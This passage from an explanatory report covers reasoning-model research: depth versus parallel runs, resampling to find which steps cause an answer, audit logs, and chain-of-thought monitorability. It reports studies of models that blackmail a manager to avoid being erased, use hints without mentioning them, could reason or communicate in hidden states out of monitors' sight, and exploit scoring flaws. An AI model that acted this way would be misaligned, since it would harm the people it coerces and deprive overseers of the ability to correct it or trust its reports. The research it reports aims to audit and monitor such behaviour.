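| FrontierMath | 5.3 points | 7.5 points | 3 / 3 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 points | 12.4 points | 14 / 5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 points | 16.0 points | 4 / 3 |
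| HealthBench Hard | 12.7 points | 15.7 points | 3 / 3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 points | 25.2 points | 12 / 13 |

Feedback had a statistically significant effect on success only for Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. The effect was largest on the exam, but it depended on telling the model whether each answer was right, which people who ask expert questions usually cannot do. Software developers often can, by running tests.

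These gains cannot be negative, because a run counts as a success if any of its submissions is right, even if the model later replaces that answer with a wrong one. The gains therefore don't account for right answers lost through revision. In a separate analysis of the runs without feedback, the researchers stopped crediting each run for its best submission. Success rates fell on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench, where models often made good answers worse. Success rates did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models kept their correct answers.

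### Splitting one budget among ten runs

McFadyen and colleagues then reanalysed the same runs to compare depth with breadth. They divided a total budget B among k runs, counted only what each run achieved in its first B ÷ k tokens, and treated a task as solved if at least one run succeeded. With a budget of 10 million tokens, pass@1 therefore describes one run of 10 million tokens and pass@10 describes ten runs of 1 million each. The first three columns below use each benchmark's full limit as the total budget. The last two show roughly where ten runs overtake one:

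| Benchmark | pass@1 | pass@10 | Gain in points | Total budget where ten runs overtake one | Tokens per run at that budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 2.8 | 9–10 million | about 1 million |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 6.3 | 5–10 million | 0.5–1 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 2.8 | 23–30 million | 2.3–3 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 18.9 | 219,000 | 22,000 |
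| HealthBench Hard | 50.1% | 78.4% | 28.3 | 23,000 | 2,300 |

Many short runs helped most on the two benchmarks without a persistent environment. A model can answer an exam question in a few thousand tokens, and a fresh start may lead it to a different approach. In a persistent environment, it first has to read files, run programs and build on the results. Each of ten runs has to repeat that preparation, so each needs a large budget before it can make progress. The FrontierMath result is too small to interpret, since 2.8 points on 12 tasks is a third of one task.

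The comparison also gives both sides the same budget but doesn't ensure that they use the same number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, at least 98% of runs without feedback ended because the model repeated itself, with budget left over. Ten runs may therefore have used more tokens than one long run, which would explain some of their advantage. It can't explain all of it, because more than 90% of FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro runs without feedback ended the same way, and using ten runs helped little there.

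Scoring errors by the judge, GPT-4o-mini, are another reason to doubt the large gain on HealthBench. On a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1, it scored 17.0% of a sample of answers more than 0.2 higher than two stronger judges did, and 18.1% more than 0.2 lower. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out on average, but pass@10 needs only one good score in ten runs, so an overrated answer can turn a failure into a success, while an underrated one often makes no difference. The exam result is more reliable, because in a similar check the judge accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers.

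### Why newer models gained less from extra runs

The gain from ten short runs was smaller for newer models on all five benchmarks, most clearly on TerminalBench and least clearly on SWE-Bench Pro. This trend is rough because it is based on only six models. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, and Opus 4.6 also did worse on TerminalBench. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that newer models often get more out of a single long run.

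On every benchmark except HealthBench, newer models also more reliably solved the tasks they could solve at all, which reduces the value of repeated runs. If a model solves half of all tasks every time and never solves the rest, ten runs solve no more tasks than one.

The advantage of ten runs would be smaller in practice, because pass@10 assumes that a correct answer is always selected if any run produces one. For Humanity's Last Exam, a system would have to rely on a vote or a verifier to choose the answer. The study's pass@1 has a milder form of the same problem, since it counts a run as correct if any submission within it is right. The calculation also pools runs with and without feedback, so some of the successes came after the model had received software feedback that its earlier answers were wrong.

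### Long sums and web searches

Long calculations give a simpler example of work that needs depth. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words, then asked them to add up the numbers for a list of words, a task that needed no planning. They measured the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even the large DeepSeek-V3 could not manage more than six words. Its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, managed more than 100, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. Majority voting lengthened the lists only marginally, though Sinha and colleagues call this result preliminary.

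If the errors were independent slips, voting should have helped much more. Suppose every wrong total is different, so a vote among five attempts returns the right total whenever at least two attempts reach it. The vote is then right 80% of the time even if each attempt is right only 49% of the time. If the chance of a slip is small and the same at every word, voting could handle a list about three times as long as a single attempt could at 80% accuracy (ln 0.49 ÷ ln 0.8 ≈ 3.2). Voting helped only marginally, which suggests that attempts tend to fail together, perhaps because the model can do only a limited amount of addition before it has to write something down.

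This is evidence against replacing written reasoning with voting, but not against dividing the work. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the sum could in theory be computed in parallel. Each branch could add up part of the list instead of attempting the whole sum.

Web searches are often easy to run in parallel, because one query may not depend on the result of another. In *CHART*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents that could take up to five turns per question and send up to five searches per turn. They write that parallel searches reduce delay and, on many questions, improve coverage. They report that a comparison with a sequential agent on a matched budget confirmed both benefits.

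Their main results compare agents at roughly equal numbers of turns, not equal numbers of searches. In five turns, an agent that searches one query at a time can make five searches, while a parallel one can make 25. The comparison is therefore closer to equal delay than equal computing. Searching in parallel more often did not always raise accuracy much. One agent searched in parallel on 42% of its turns and answered 50.7% of general questions correctly, and another did so on 85% of its turns and answered 51.2%. On shopping questions, the same two agents searched in parallel on 17% and 59% of turns and scored 38.1% and 43.7%. The agents had different training, so parallel search may not explain all of that difference.

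### Features that favour depth or breadth

| Feature of the task | Favours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Each step needs the result of the one before | Depth | Routes through a network; long sums without written reasoning |
| A solution takes many steps, and a restart loses correct work | Depth | Hard Sudokus; joined CountDown puzzles |
| A run must build up files or other results before it can succeed | Depth, until each run has a large budget | TerminalBench, SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath |
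| The model either always or never solves the task | Depth, because repetition adds little | Smaller gains from extra runs for newer, more consistent models |
| A short attempt has a fair chance, and results vary between attempts | Breadth | Humanity's Last Exam; CountDown |
| A cheap and reliable check is available | Breadth | CountDown, where the advantage disappeared under a majority vote |
| Parts of the work do not depend on each other | Breadth, through subtasks | Parallel web searches |
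| Delay matters more than cost | Breadth | Short attempts can run side by side |

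## Which steps and branches caused the answer?

A step helped cause an answer if the model would have given that answer less often without it. A reader cannot establish this from the trace, because the trace records only one of the many texts the model could have written. Researchers therefore use resampling. They go back to a chosen point, have the model write the rest many times, and compare the answers.

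### Why one trace is not enough

The software picks each token partly at random, so the same question can lead to different lines of reasoning. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) proposed that replacing a single token with another likely one can significantly change the outcome. In the 24 game, a model might open with 9 + 4 in 60% of its attempts and with 13 − 9 in most of the others. A trace shows the opening the model took, but not how likely the other openings were or where they would have led.

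Steps that read alike can also have very different effects. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, compare two steps from one solution to a geometry problem. In both, the model suspects a mistake and decides to check its work. The first check did not change the model's chance of reaching its final answer. The second uncovered a wrong sign in one point's position and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

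They then tested whether language models could find the consequential steps by reading the solutions. A step counted as consequential if it changed the chance of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points, which was true of only 1.8% of steps in the main test. The best model without special training reached about a ninth of the highest score that noise in the measurements allowed. Models trained for the task reached roughly half of that maximum on solutions with wrong answers, but only 10–20% on correct ones. The result on wrong answers may rest partly on an easy clue, since the wrong answer often appeared suddenly in the last step.

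A sentence can look decisive merely because it comes just before the answer. In one experiment in *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), a model had to choose whether to interview a job applicant. Traces with the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a "no" 99% of the time, but writing that sentence had almost no effect on the answer, because the earlier text had already determined it.

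Deleting a single step and checking whether the answer changes also doesn't reliably show whether that step caused the answer. The model may write the same idea again a few lines later or recover the answer from other steps. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) cites recovery from other steps to explain why its own single-step interventions revealed little.

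### Resampling a sentence

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measure the importance of a sentence S as follows:

1. Keep the text up to and including S, have the model finish it 100 times, and record the answers.
2. Keep only the text before S and have the model continue it 100 times. Each continuation begins with a new sentence, T.
3. Discard the continuations in which T means much the same as S, according to a program that compares the meanings of sentences.
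4. Compare the answers that remain with those from the first step.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are:

importance(S) = sum over all answers a of P(a) × ln(P(a) ÷ Q(a))

Here Q(a) is the share of continuations with S that end in answer a, and P(a) is the share without S, after the filter in step 3. The result is zero if the two distributions are the same.

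Take a model that has opened the 24 game with 9 + 4, and let S be "No way to 24. Back to 4, 9, 10, 13." There are two outcomes, solved and not solved:

| Continuations | Number | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| With S | 100 | 80 |
| Without S, but T means the same | 60 | 48 |
| Without S, and T means something else | 40 | 16 |

The filter removes the middle row. The success rate is then 40% without S and 80% with it:

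0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.2) = −0.28 + 0.66 = 0.38

If the middle row stayed in, the success rate without S would be 64% and the importance only 0.07, because the model would usually have backtracked anyway. However, Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimate becomes unreliable when only a few continuations remain after filtering, for example fewer than ten.

The measure also doesn't show whether a sentence raised or lowered the success rate. A sentence that lowered it from 60% to 20% would score 0.38 too. Du and colleagues prefer the advantage, which is the chance of a given answer with S minus the average chance just before S. In the example, this is 80% − 64%, or +16 points.

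A step can be necessary even if it has little or no advantage. Once the model has only 4 and 6 left, it will almost certainly write 4 × 6 = 24, so writing that step hardly changes the chance of success, although there is no solution without it. Resampling finds the points where the outcome was still uncertain, which are not always the steps that the solution logically depends on.

### Planning and backtracking sentences

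Bogdan and colleagues resampled 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The traces covered ten mathematics problems that the model solved 25–75% of the time, with one correct and one wrong trace for each. Sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or backtracked influenced the final answer more than calculations or recalled facts did. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

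An older method cuts the trace off at each sentence and makes the model answer immediately. Calculations mattered most by that test. One problem shows why the two methods disagree. The model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, without a leading zero. In sentence 13, the model decided to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, and its chance of answering correctly rose sharply. Forcing an answer at that point misses the change, because the model has not yet done the conversion.

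Twenty traces are a small sample, and a single decision is most likely to matter on problems that a model solves about half the time. Du and colleagues' results from a larger set of problems agree only in part. In correct solutions by Qwen3-1.7B, expressions of doubt often mattered, but calculations did too when reasoning mode was on.

### Stated reasons and resilience

Macar and colleagues applied resampling to a case where the cause matters more than in a mathematics problem. A model plays Alex, an assistant that handles a company's email. Alex reads that Kyle, a manager, will erase it at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. Some models then threaten to expose him. Their traces contain sentences such as "My primary goal is survival", which an auditor could easily take for the motive.

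The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1-0528, two Qwen models and a large Nemotron model. For each model, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations, or rollouts, for each sentence in them. Another model sorted the responses into six types, from acceptance to explicit blackmail, and labelled what each sentence did.

With the ordinary importance measure, all types of sentence came out about equally important. That measure only removes an idea from one position, and the model can bring it back later. Macar and colleagues therefore measured resilience, the number of times an idea returns before it stays away:

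1. Cut the text just before the sentence and have the model continue.
2. Search the new text for the sentence closest in meaning to the original.
3. If the match is close enough, add one to the score, cut the text before the match and repeat.
4. Stop when no close match appears.

They then recalculated importance using only the rollouts in which the idea never returned. Sentences about self-preservation were the least resilient in all four models. These sentences disappeared after about one to four rounds, and their importance was only about 0.001–0.003. If two outcomes were about equally likely, such a value would mean a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points. Sentences that planned the blackmail were harder to remove and affected the outcome more.

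The labelling rules make this result somewhat stronger. Plans that emphasized survival counted as self-preservation, which should have raised that group's importance, yet its importance remained negligible. In these runs, the stated wish to survive seems to have accompanied the decision more than it caused it.

Self-preservation may still have played a part. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and point out that text and internal states can differ. The emails about the shutdown also stayed in the context throughout, so they could influence the model whether or not it wrote about survival. All the traces came from one scenario and had ended in blackmail.

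### Testing a trace by editing it

As a simpler test, an auditor might write a sentence of doubt into the trace and see whether the decision changes. Macar and colleagues compared inserted sentences like this with ones the model generated itself at the same point in the trace. The sentences expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to stop. The researchers wrote some of the inserted sentences by hand and took others from another model or from the same model in a different context. To get the model's own sentences, they had it continue from the chosen point many times and kept continuations that opened with the intended meaning.

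The first three kinds hardly changed how often the model threatened anyone. The sentences the model had produced at that point had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. In conference slides on the work, Macar and colleagues suggest that a model ignores or overwrites text that does not fit what it would have written. For example, after the handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this", the model in one trace went on discussing Kyle's keycard. After its own "However, that's speculative", it dropped the idea it had been considering and thought about writing to the board.

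The effects on the next few words were less one-sided, and in mathematics they went the other way. The table shows how often the model carried on as though the inserted sentence were not there:

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 9.2% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 24.2% |
| Same model, different context | 27.6% | 22.5% |
| Same model, resampled at that point | 11.4% | 32.3% |

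A generic "let me check that" may fit almost anywhere in a calculation, but a doubt about a plan has to be specific to that plan. Artificial edits can also have large effects. For example, deleting failed branches made models more accurate.

The main danger for an auditor is a false negative. If the auditor inserts a handwritten doubt into the trace and the decision doesn't change, the wording may be the reason, and a doubt the model generated itself might have changed the decision. Auditors should therefore sample replacement sentences from the model at the same point in the trace. If hundreds of samples never produce the intended doubt, the auditor learns that the doubt was unlikely, but not how it would have affected the decision.

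A model could also behave differently because it notices the tampering. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* with four large open models, including GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek V3.2. They altered half of the traces and warned the models that this might have happened. The models' accuracy at detecting the changes was generally only a little above the 50% expected from guessing, and often the difference was not significant, even when half of the trace was missing. Without a warning, the models did no better than chance. An edit can therefore fail without the model being able to report that anything is wrong.

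Napa and colleagues could not test the leading commercial models because the developers do not let users supply part of a chain of thought for the model to continue. Resampling from the middle of a trace requires the same access, so outside auditors would need the developers' help to do it on those models.

### A cause that the text never mentions

Resampling can also reveal the influence of something that is absent from the reasoning. Macar and colleagues gave a small reasoning model multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They selected 40 questions on which the hint made the model at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose that answer. For each question, they chose a trace that ended in the hinted answer with no mention of the hint.

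They then transplanted the reasoning by placing the first sentence of the trace after the same question without the hint, and had the model finish the trace 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The model could no longer read the hint, so any remaining influence from it had to come through the transplanted text.

The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as the transplanted text grew longer, with no single sentence responsible, so an auditor looking for one false sentence would find nothing. If each of 40 sentences added 1.5 points, together they would raise the share by 60 points, but none would come near the 10-point threshold that Du and colleagues use for a consequential step.

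Some of this rise comes from the experiment's design, because every transplanted trace had ended in the hinted answer, and adding more of any trace tends to make that trace's answer more likely. Comparing these traces with unhinted ones that reached the same wrong answer would show how much the hint contributed.

Another result avoids this problem because it uses all the traces, whatever their answers. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen the hint. If hinted traces were shorter, that may explain part of the drop. Still, the drop suggests that whether a model reconsiders can depend on something its reasoning doesn't mention, and an auditor reading the trace cannot tell that the model would otherwise have written "Wait".

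Macar and colleagues found something similar in the hiring experiment, where the applicant's name indicated ethnicity and gender. The names changed which considerations Qwen3-8B wrote about. In a statistical analysis, these changes accounted for 77.5% of the difference between Black women and White men, although that figure is based on correlations, not resampling.

A hint can also settle the answer at once. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B stories in which readers had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, along with a cue that suggested the opposite. The cue raised agreement with its suggested answer from 37% to 95%. The model still wrote out its reasoning, but the share of traces with any consequential step fell from 58% to 15%.

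### Deliberation after the answer is settled

Internal states offer another way to find out when a model has settled on an answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. These small classifiers predict a model's eventual answer from the numbers inside its network. At each point in a trace, the researchers compared the probe's prediction with that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could read only the text so far and could decline to guess.

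On MMLU, a set of questions that mostly test recall, the probe could predict the answer long before the reader could. One question asked what "New World Order" meant. The probe's confidence was above 90% from the start, but DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

The pattern was much weaker on GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions. The researchers measured the difference between how fast the probe and the reader improved over a trace. A value near zero means that the text revealed the answer about as fast as the internal states did. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so GPT-OSS still produced some performative reasoning on the harder questions.

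Stopping early provides more direct evidence that the later text often has little effect on the answer. The researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU as soon as the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's answer. This kept 97% of the original accuracy with 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% also kept 97% of the accuracy, with half the tokens. These are averages, and late steps sometimes change the answer. On a question about Python, the probe was 90% confident in a wrong answer until the model generated a step about a difference between two versions of the language and corrected its answer.

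Backtracking was less common in traces where the probe's confidence stayed high. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU traces, it stayed above 90% throughout, and these traces had 2.0 changes of course per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the rest. Boppana and colleagues conclude that such changes are genuine when they appear and occur "almost exclusively" alongside large shifts in belief. Their numbers support a weaker claim, because the most confident traces still had nearly half the rate of the others. They also found no consistent order between written reconsiderations and shifts in the probe. Which came first depended on the model, the questions and the length of text they examined.

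Resampling estimates how likely the model is to reach the correct answer if it continues from a given step, whereas a probe tests whether the answer is already present at that step. Using resampling, Du and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B had a better than even chance of a correct answer from the first step onward in 61% of responses with reasoning mode on, compared with 24% with it off. They infer that reasoning models have effectively solved more problems before they begin. But each rollout includes all the reasoning that the model goes on to write, so a high chance at the start may reflect work the model has yet to do.

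### The cost of resampling

If a trace has n sentences and L tokens, and the researchers generate R rollouts per sentence, each rollout replaces about half of the trace on average:

tokens generated ≈ R × n × L ÷ 2

The average trace in Bogdan and colleagues' study had 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Running 100 rollouts per sentence generates about 30 million tokens, or 7,200 times the length of the trace. Doubling the length of a trace quadruples this total, because there are twice as many sentences and each rollout has twice as much text to regenerate. Du and colleagues, whose reasoning traces could exceed 1,000 steps, used 50 rollouts per step and left out traces with more than 600 steps.

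Small effects take even more rollouts to detect. With 100 rollouts, a share near 50% has a standard error of 5 points. Detecting a 2-point effect, like those that might add up in a hinted trace, would take around 5,000 rollouts per sentence. Macar and colleagues consider the method better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model as it runs. In the hiring experiment, they reduced computation by resampling only once per sentence across 500 traces per applicant and grouping similar sentences. This shows the usual effect of each kind of sentence, but not what caused a particular applicant's rejection.

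Branches change the calculation. Take an opening of 20 sentences, four branches of 30 sentences each, and a final answer of 10 sentences written from all the branches. A rollout from the opening has to regenerate everything after it, while one from inside a branch can leave the other three alone:

| Where the rollout starts | Sentences to resample | Average sentences regenerated | Total for one rollout each |
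|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 20 | 140 | 2,800 |
| Branches | 120 | 25 | 3,000 |
| Final answer | 10 | 5 | 50 |

The tree requires a total of 5,850 sentences, compared with 11,250 for a single chain of the same 150 sentences. Doubling the number of branches to eight nearly doubles the tree's total.

This saving depends on testing one branch at a time, which can miss the cause. If five branches all answer 18 and the system takes a vote, regenerating any one of them leaves the result at 18. Each branch would have an importance of zero, although together they determined the answer. To find such shared causes, an auditor would have to regenerate branches in groups. Five branches have 31 possible groups of one or more, and ten have 1,023. An idea removed from one branch may likewise survive in another and return when the system merges them.

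## What must an audit record contain, and what is often missing?

An audit record must let someone reconstruct what the model could read at each point in its reasoning and what the surrounding program did with the text. Records are incomplete when systems discard rejected branches, show users only a summary, or overwrite text without saving the earlier version. Even a complete text log omits the computation in the model's hidden states.

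### What to write down

| Field | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Identifier and parent of every branch | How many lines of reasoning there were and where each one started |
| Exact context | What the model could read as it wrote, including failed steps and text from other branches |
| Model version and sampling settings | Which model wrote the text, and how much chance there was in its choice of tokens |
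| Tool calls and results | Which information came from outside the model |
| Scores | How the verifier ranked the branches, including any it overrated |
| Reason for pruning | Whether a branch ended because of an error, a low score or a token limit |
| Merge rule | Whether the answer came from a vote, a selection or new writing |
| Text of every deletion | What the model had read before the text disappeared |

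Tool calls also need a log of what they changed outside the context.

The exact context takes the most space. In a run of 100 steps with 50 tokens each, saving the full context before every step would take 247,500 tokens, although the run itself has only 5,000. Saving each step once and listing the identifiers of the steps in each context takes much less space. With that record, the model version and the settings, an auditor can resample from any point in the run.

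For each deletion, the log should also record whether the software recomputed the numbers it stores for later text, because those numbers can carry information from the deleted passage. Otherwise, an auditor who resamples from the remaining text may not reproduce the conditions of the original run.

### The 24 game as a log

Suppose a program opens two branches from the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13. A verifier scores each step from 0 to 1, and a calculator checks the results. The model version and settings stay the same, and the model calls no tools, so the table omits those fields.

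| ID | Parent | Context | Text written | Score | What the program did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Question | Question | 9 + 4 = 13 (left: 10, 13, 13) | 0.6 | Continued |
| A2 | A1 | Question, A1 | No way to 24 | 0 | Pruned the branch: the calculator found no solution |
| B1 | Question | Question | 13 − 9 = 4 (left: 4, 4, 10) | 0.5 | Continued |
| B2 | B1 | Question, B1 | 10 − 4 = 6, 4 × 6 = 24 | 1 | Kept the branch: the result is 24 |
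| Merge | A2, B2 | None | None | None | Returned B's formula. Rule: take the first branch that reaches 24 |

If the system saves only the winning branch, two rows remain:

| ID | Parent | Context | Text written | Score | What the program did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Question | Question | 13 − 9 = 4 (left: 4, 4, 10) | 0.5 | Continued |
| B2 | B1 | Question, B1 | 10 − 4 = 6, 4 × 6 = 24 | 1 | Returned the formula |

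An auditor can still confirm that the formula is right, but can no longer answer these questions:

- Did the system try any other opening?
- Why did it drop that opening, and was it right to?
- Did the verifier give a higher score to a dead end than to the opening that worked?
- What rule selected branch B?
- How many tokens did the whole search use?

The number of losing branches also affects how much to trust the winner. In the earlier example of an imperfect verifier, the top-scoring answer was much less reliable when chosen from 100 candidates than from ten. A log of only the winning branch could look the same in both cases.

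### Storing the links

Because the rows refer to one another, a graph is a convenient way to store them. W3C PROV, a web standard for recording where data came from, has three basic types of item: entities, such as a piece of text; activities, such as a call to a model; and agents, the people or software responsible. Part of the 24-game log might look like this:

```
B2       was generated by      call 4
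call 4   used                  question, B1
call 4   was associated with   model version
answer   was generated by      merge
merge    used                  A2, B2
```

The last line matters most for the losing branch because, without the link from the merge to A2, an auditor tracing the answer backwards would reach B2, B1 and the question but miss branch A.

*Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (Moghaddam, 2026) proposes using this standard for official decisions, such as whether someone qualifies for a public benefit. A language model drafts an argument as a graph of claims, rules, evidence and assumptions. An ordinary program then checks that every claim either links to approved evidence or is labeled as an assumption for a person to approve. Each item the model writes must also link to the model version, prompt version, retrieved sources and any human edits.

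The same kind of graph could store branches of reasoning, but Moghaddam designed it for finished arguments. The required links do not include sampling settings. The published algorithm saves an argument and its history only after the argument passes the checks. If a draft fails, the system tries to repair it, and no step saves the failed version. The paper also describes a service that records model calls and acceptance decisions, which could fill part of this gap. It gives worked examples but does not measure how well auditors could use the resulting records.

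### When the reasoning is missing from what users see

Many commercial models give users only a summary of their reasoning. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, excluded GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash from their study for this reason. A summary may omit a failed branch, and an outside auditor cannot compare it with the original reasoning.

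The final answer can leave out even more. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open-weight models 498 questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. He took the 10,506 responses in which the model chose the hinted wrong answer and searched the thinking text and the answer separately for words related to the hint:

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer does not mention it |
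|---|---|---|
| Thinking text mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Thinking text does not mention it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would find the hint mentioned in about 33% of cases, compared with 88% for someone who also read the thinking text. This gap varied widely between models. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in none of its 819 answers but in 93.0% of its thinking texts. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned it in the thinking text but not in the answer in only 19.6% of cases.

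The gap may be smaller than these figures suggest. Young calls keyword matching conservative because it misses paraphrases, but his keywords include common words such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which can appear for other reasons. The thinking text is usually much longer than the answer, so it is more likely to contain them by chance. Some models would also have chosen the same wrong answer without the hint. The finding that thinking text usually contains relevant material missing from the answer still holds, but the exact share is uncertain.

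Compaction can create a similar gap in the developer's own records. Li and colleagues found that models sometimes reject workable branches for false reasons, and a summary can keep the false reason but omit the evidence against it. An auditor therefore needs the original text, the summary, and the point where the summary replaced the original. The original can stay on disk, where it doesn't use up the model's context.

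### Reasoning in hidden states

Saved text cannot capture what a model computes in its hidden states before it writes the next token. However, the model's design limits how many of these computations it can do in sequence without producing text. In 2026, Google DeepMind researchers proposed a measure of that limit called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of dependent calculations that does not pass through something readable.

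Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommends that AI companies report this measure. In a companion document, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, gives an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ layers × (4 × ⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ context length⌉ + 17)

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Take a hypothetical model with 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a context of 131,072 tokens. The two logarithms are 12 and 17, so the depth is 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Here is how some changes to the model would affect it:

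| Design | Approximate depth |
|---|---|
| Original model | 4,920 |
| Context twice as long | 4,980 |
| All 60 layers run three times in a loop before each token | 14,760 |
| 1,000 steps of reasoning in hidden states, with no text between them | 4,920,000 |

A long chain of thought doesn't increase a model's depth, because depth is measured between readable points and each token counts as one. Compaction into a text summary and text messages between agents don't increase it either. Redwood found no open-source model with written reasoning that had a depth above 17,000, and would be surprised if any commercial one had more than twice that.

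Depth is an upper limit on how much sequential work a model could do out of sight, but it does not show how much of that work went into a given answer. A model that writes gibberish can also have a low depth, because Redwood counts text as readable if the model first learned to write it from human-readable material, even if later training made the reasoning impossible to follow. Conversely, Redwood attributes DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high depth to a flaw in the definition, because the model does many sequential calculations that involve very little computing.

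Redwood's proposal covers all general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public ones were six months earlier, including internal prototypes. Outside evaluators would verify the figures, but they might not need to see the design, since employee interviews and a way for staff to report false claims could be enough. Redwood also wants companies to publish regular evidence on how well monitors can follow their models, and a policy on how they will trade off performance against the ability to monitor them.

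Another approach is to measure what a model can do without writing anything down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this with mathematics problems, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about six minutes for earlier models. A trace that shows little work is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that the model did little reasoning.

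### Following text between runs

When runs can influence one another, a separate record of each run is not enough. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) includes understanding past incidents in its definition of oversight, and links to an August 2026 investigation of about 1,200 OpenAI agents by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. That many agents form about 720,000 pairs that could have exchanged text. Separate traces would show what each agent wrote, but an investigator also needs to know which agents read it and when. If every message has an identifier, and the log records that identifier in the context of each run that read the message, the investigator can trace messages between runs without comparing every pair of traces.

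A saved record can also help test new monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed recorded activity from the same incident through its expanded system. The system raised an alert more than 30 hours before the most serious stage. This is less convincing than a test on a new incident, because OpenAI already knew what had happened, but it could not have run the test without the recording.

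An audit record that tracks only text links between agents will miss some communication if the agents can exchange hidden states. They could pass those states directly, store them in a shared memory or share some of the numbers the software saves for earlier tokens. Redwood Research warns that this last method could allow worrying communication while hardly raising opaque serial depth, so it asks companies to describe such links separately. A log could include the exchanged numbers so that researchers could rerun the exchange or train probes on it, but nobody could read them as they would a message.

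### Testing whether a monitor can use the record

A complete record helps only if someone can tell from it what the model did. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Most of the tests here measure only what a monitor can predict from written reasoning.

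OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations across 24 environments. They fall into three types:

| Type | What the monitor has to find |
|---|---|
| Intervention | The influence of a deliberate change to the task, such as an added hint |
| Process | The method the model used, on a problem that only a few methods can solve |
| Outcome property | A feature of the result, such as whether the model exploited a flaw in the scoring |

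*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines OpenAI's main measure, g-mean², as the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of other cases that it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and clears 90% of the others scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a different measure, which allows for successes that would have happened without the hint. Suppose a hint raises a model's success rate from 40% to 80%. At least half of the successes with the hint are due to it. If the monitor attributes 45% of all successes with the hint to the hint, it scores 0.45 ÷ 0.5 = 0.9. This is fairer than expecting the monitor to flag every success, but the score does not penalize false alarms, so a monitor that flagged every success would get the maximum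 of 1.

In almost every setting OpenAI tested, monitors did much better when they could read the chain of thought than when they saw only actions and final outputs. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor, and differences between models are unlikely to explain this because OpenAI varied the reasoning effort of the same models. A smaller model with more reasoning could also nearly match a larger model with less, while being easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computing and any lost capability a "monitorability tax". The comparison between model sizes is less certain, because OpenAI trained each model only once and one did not fit the trend.

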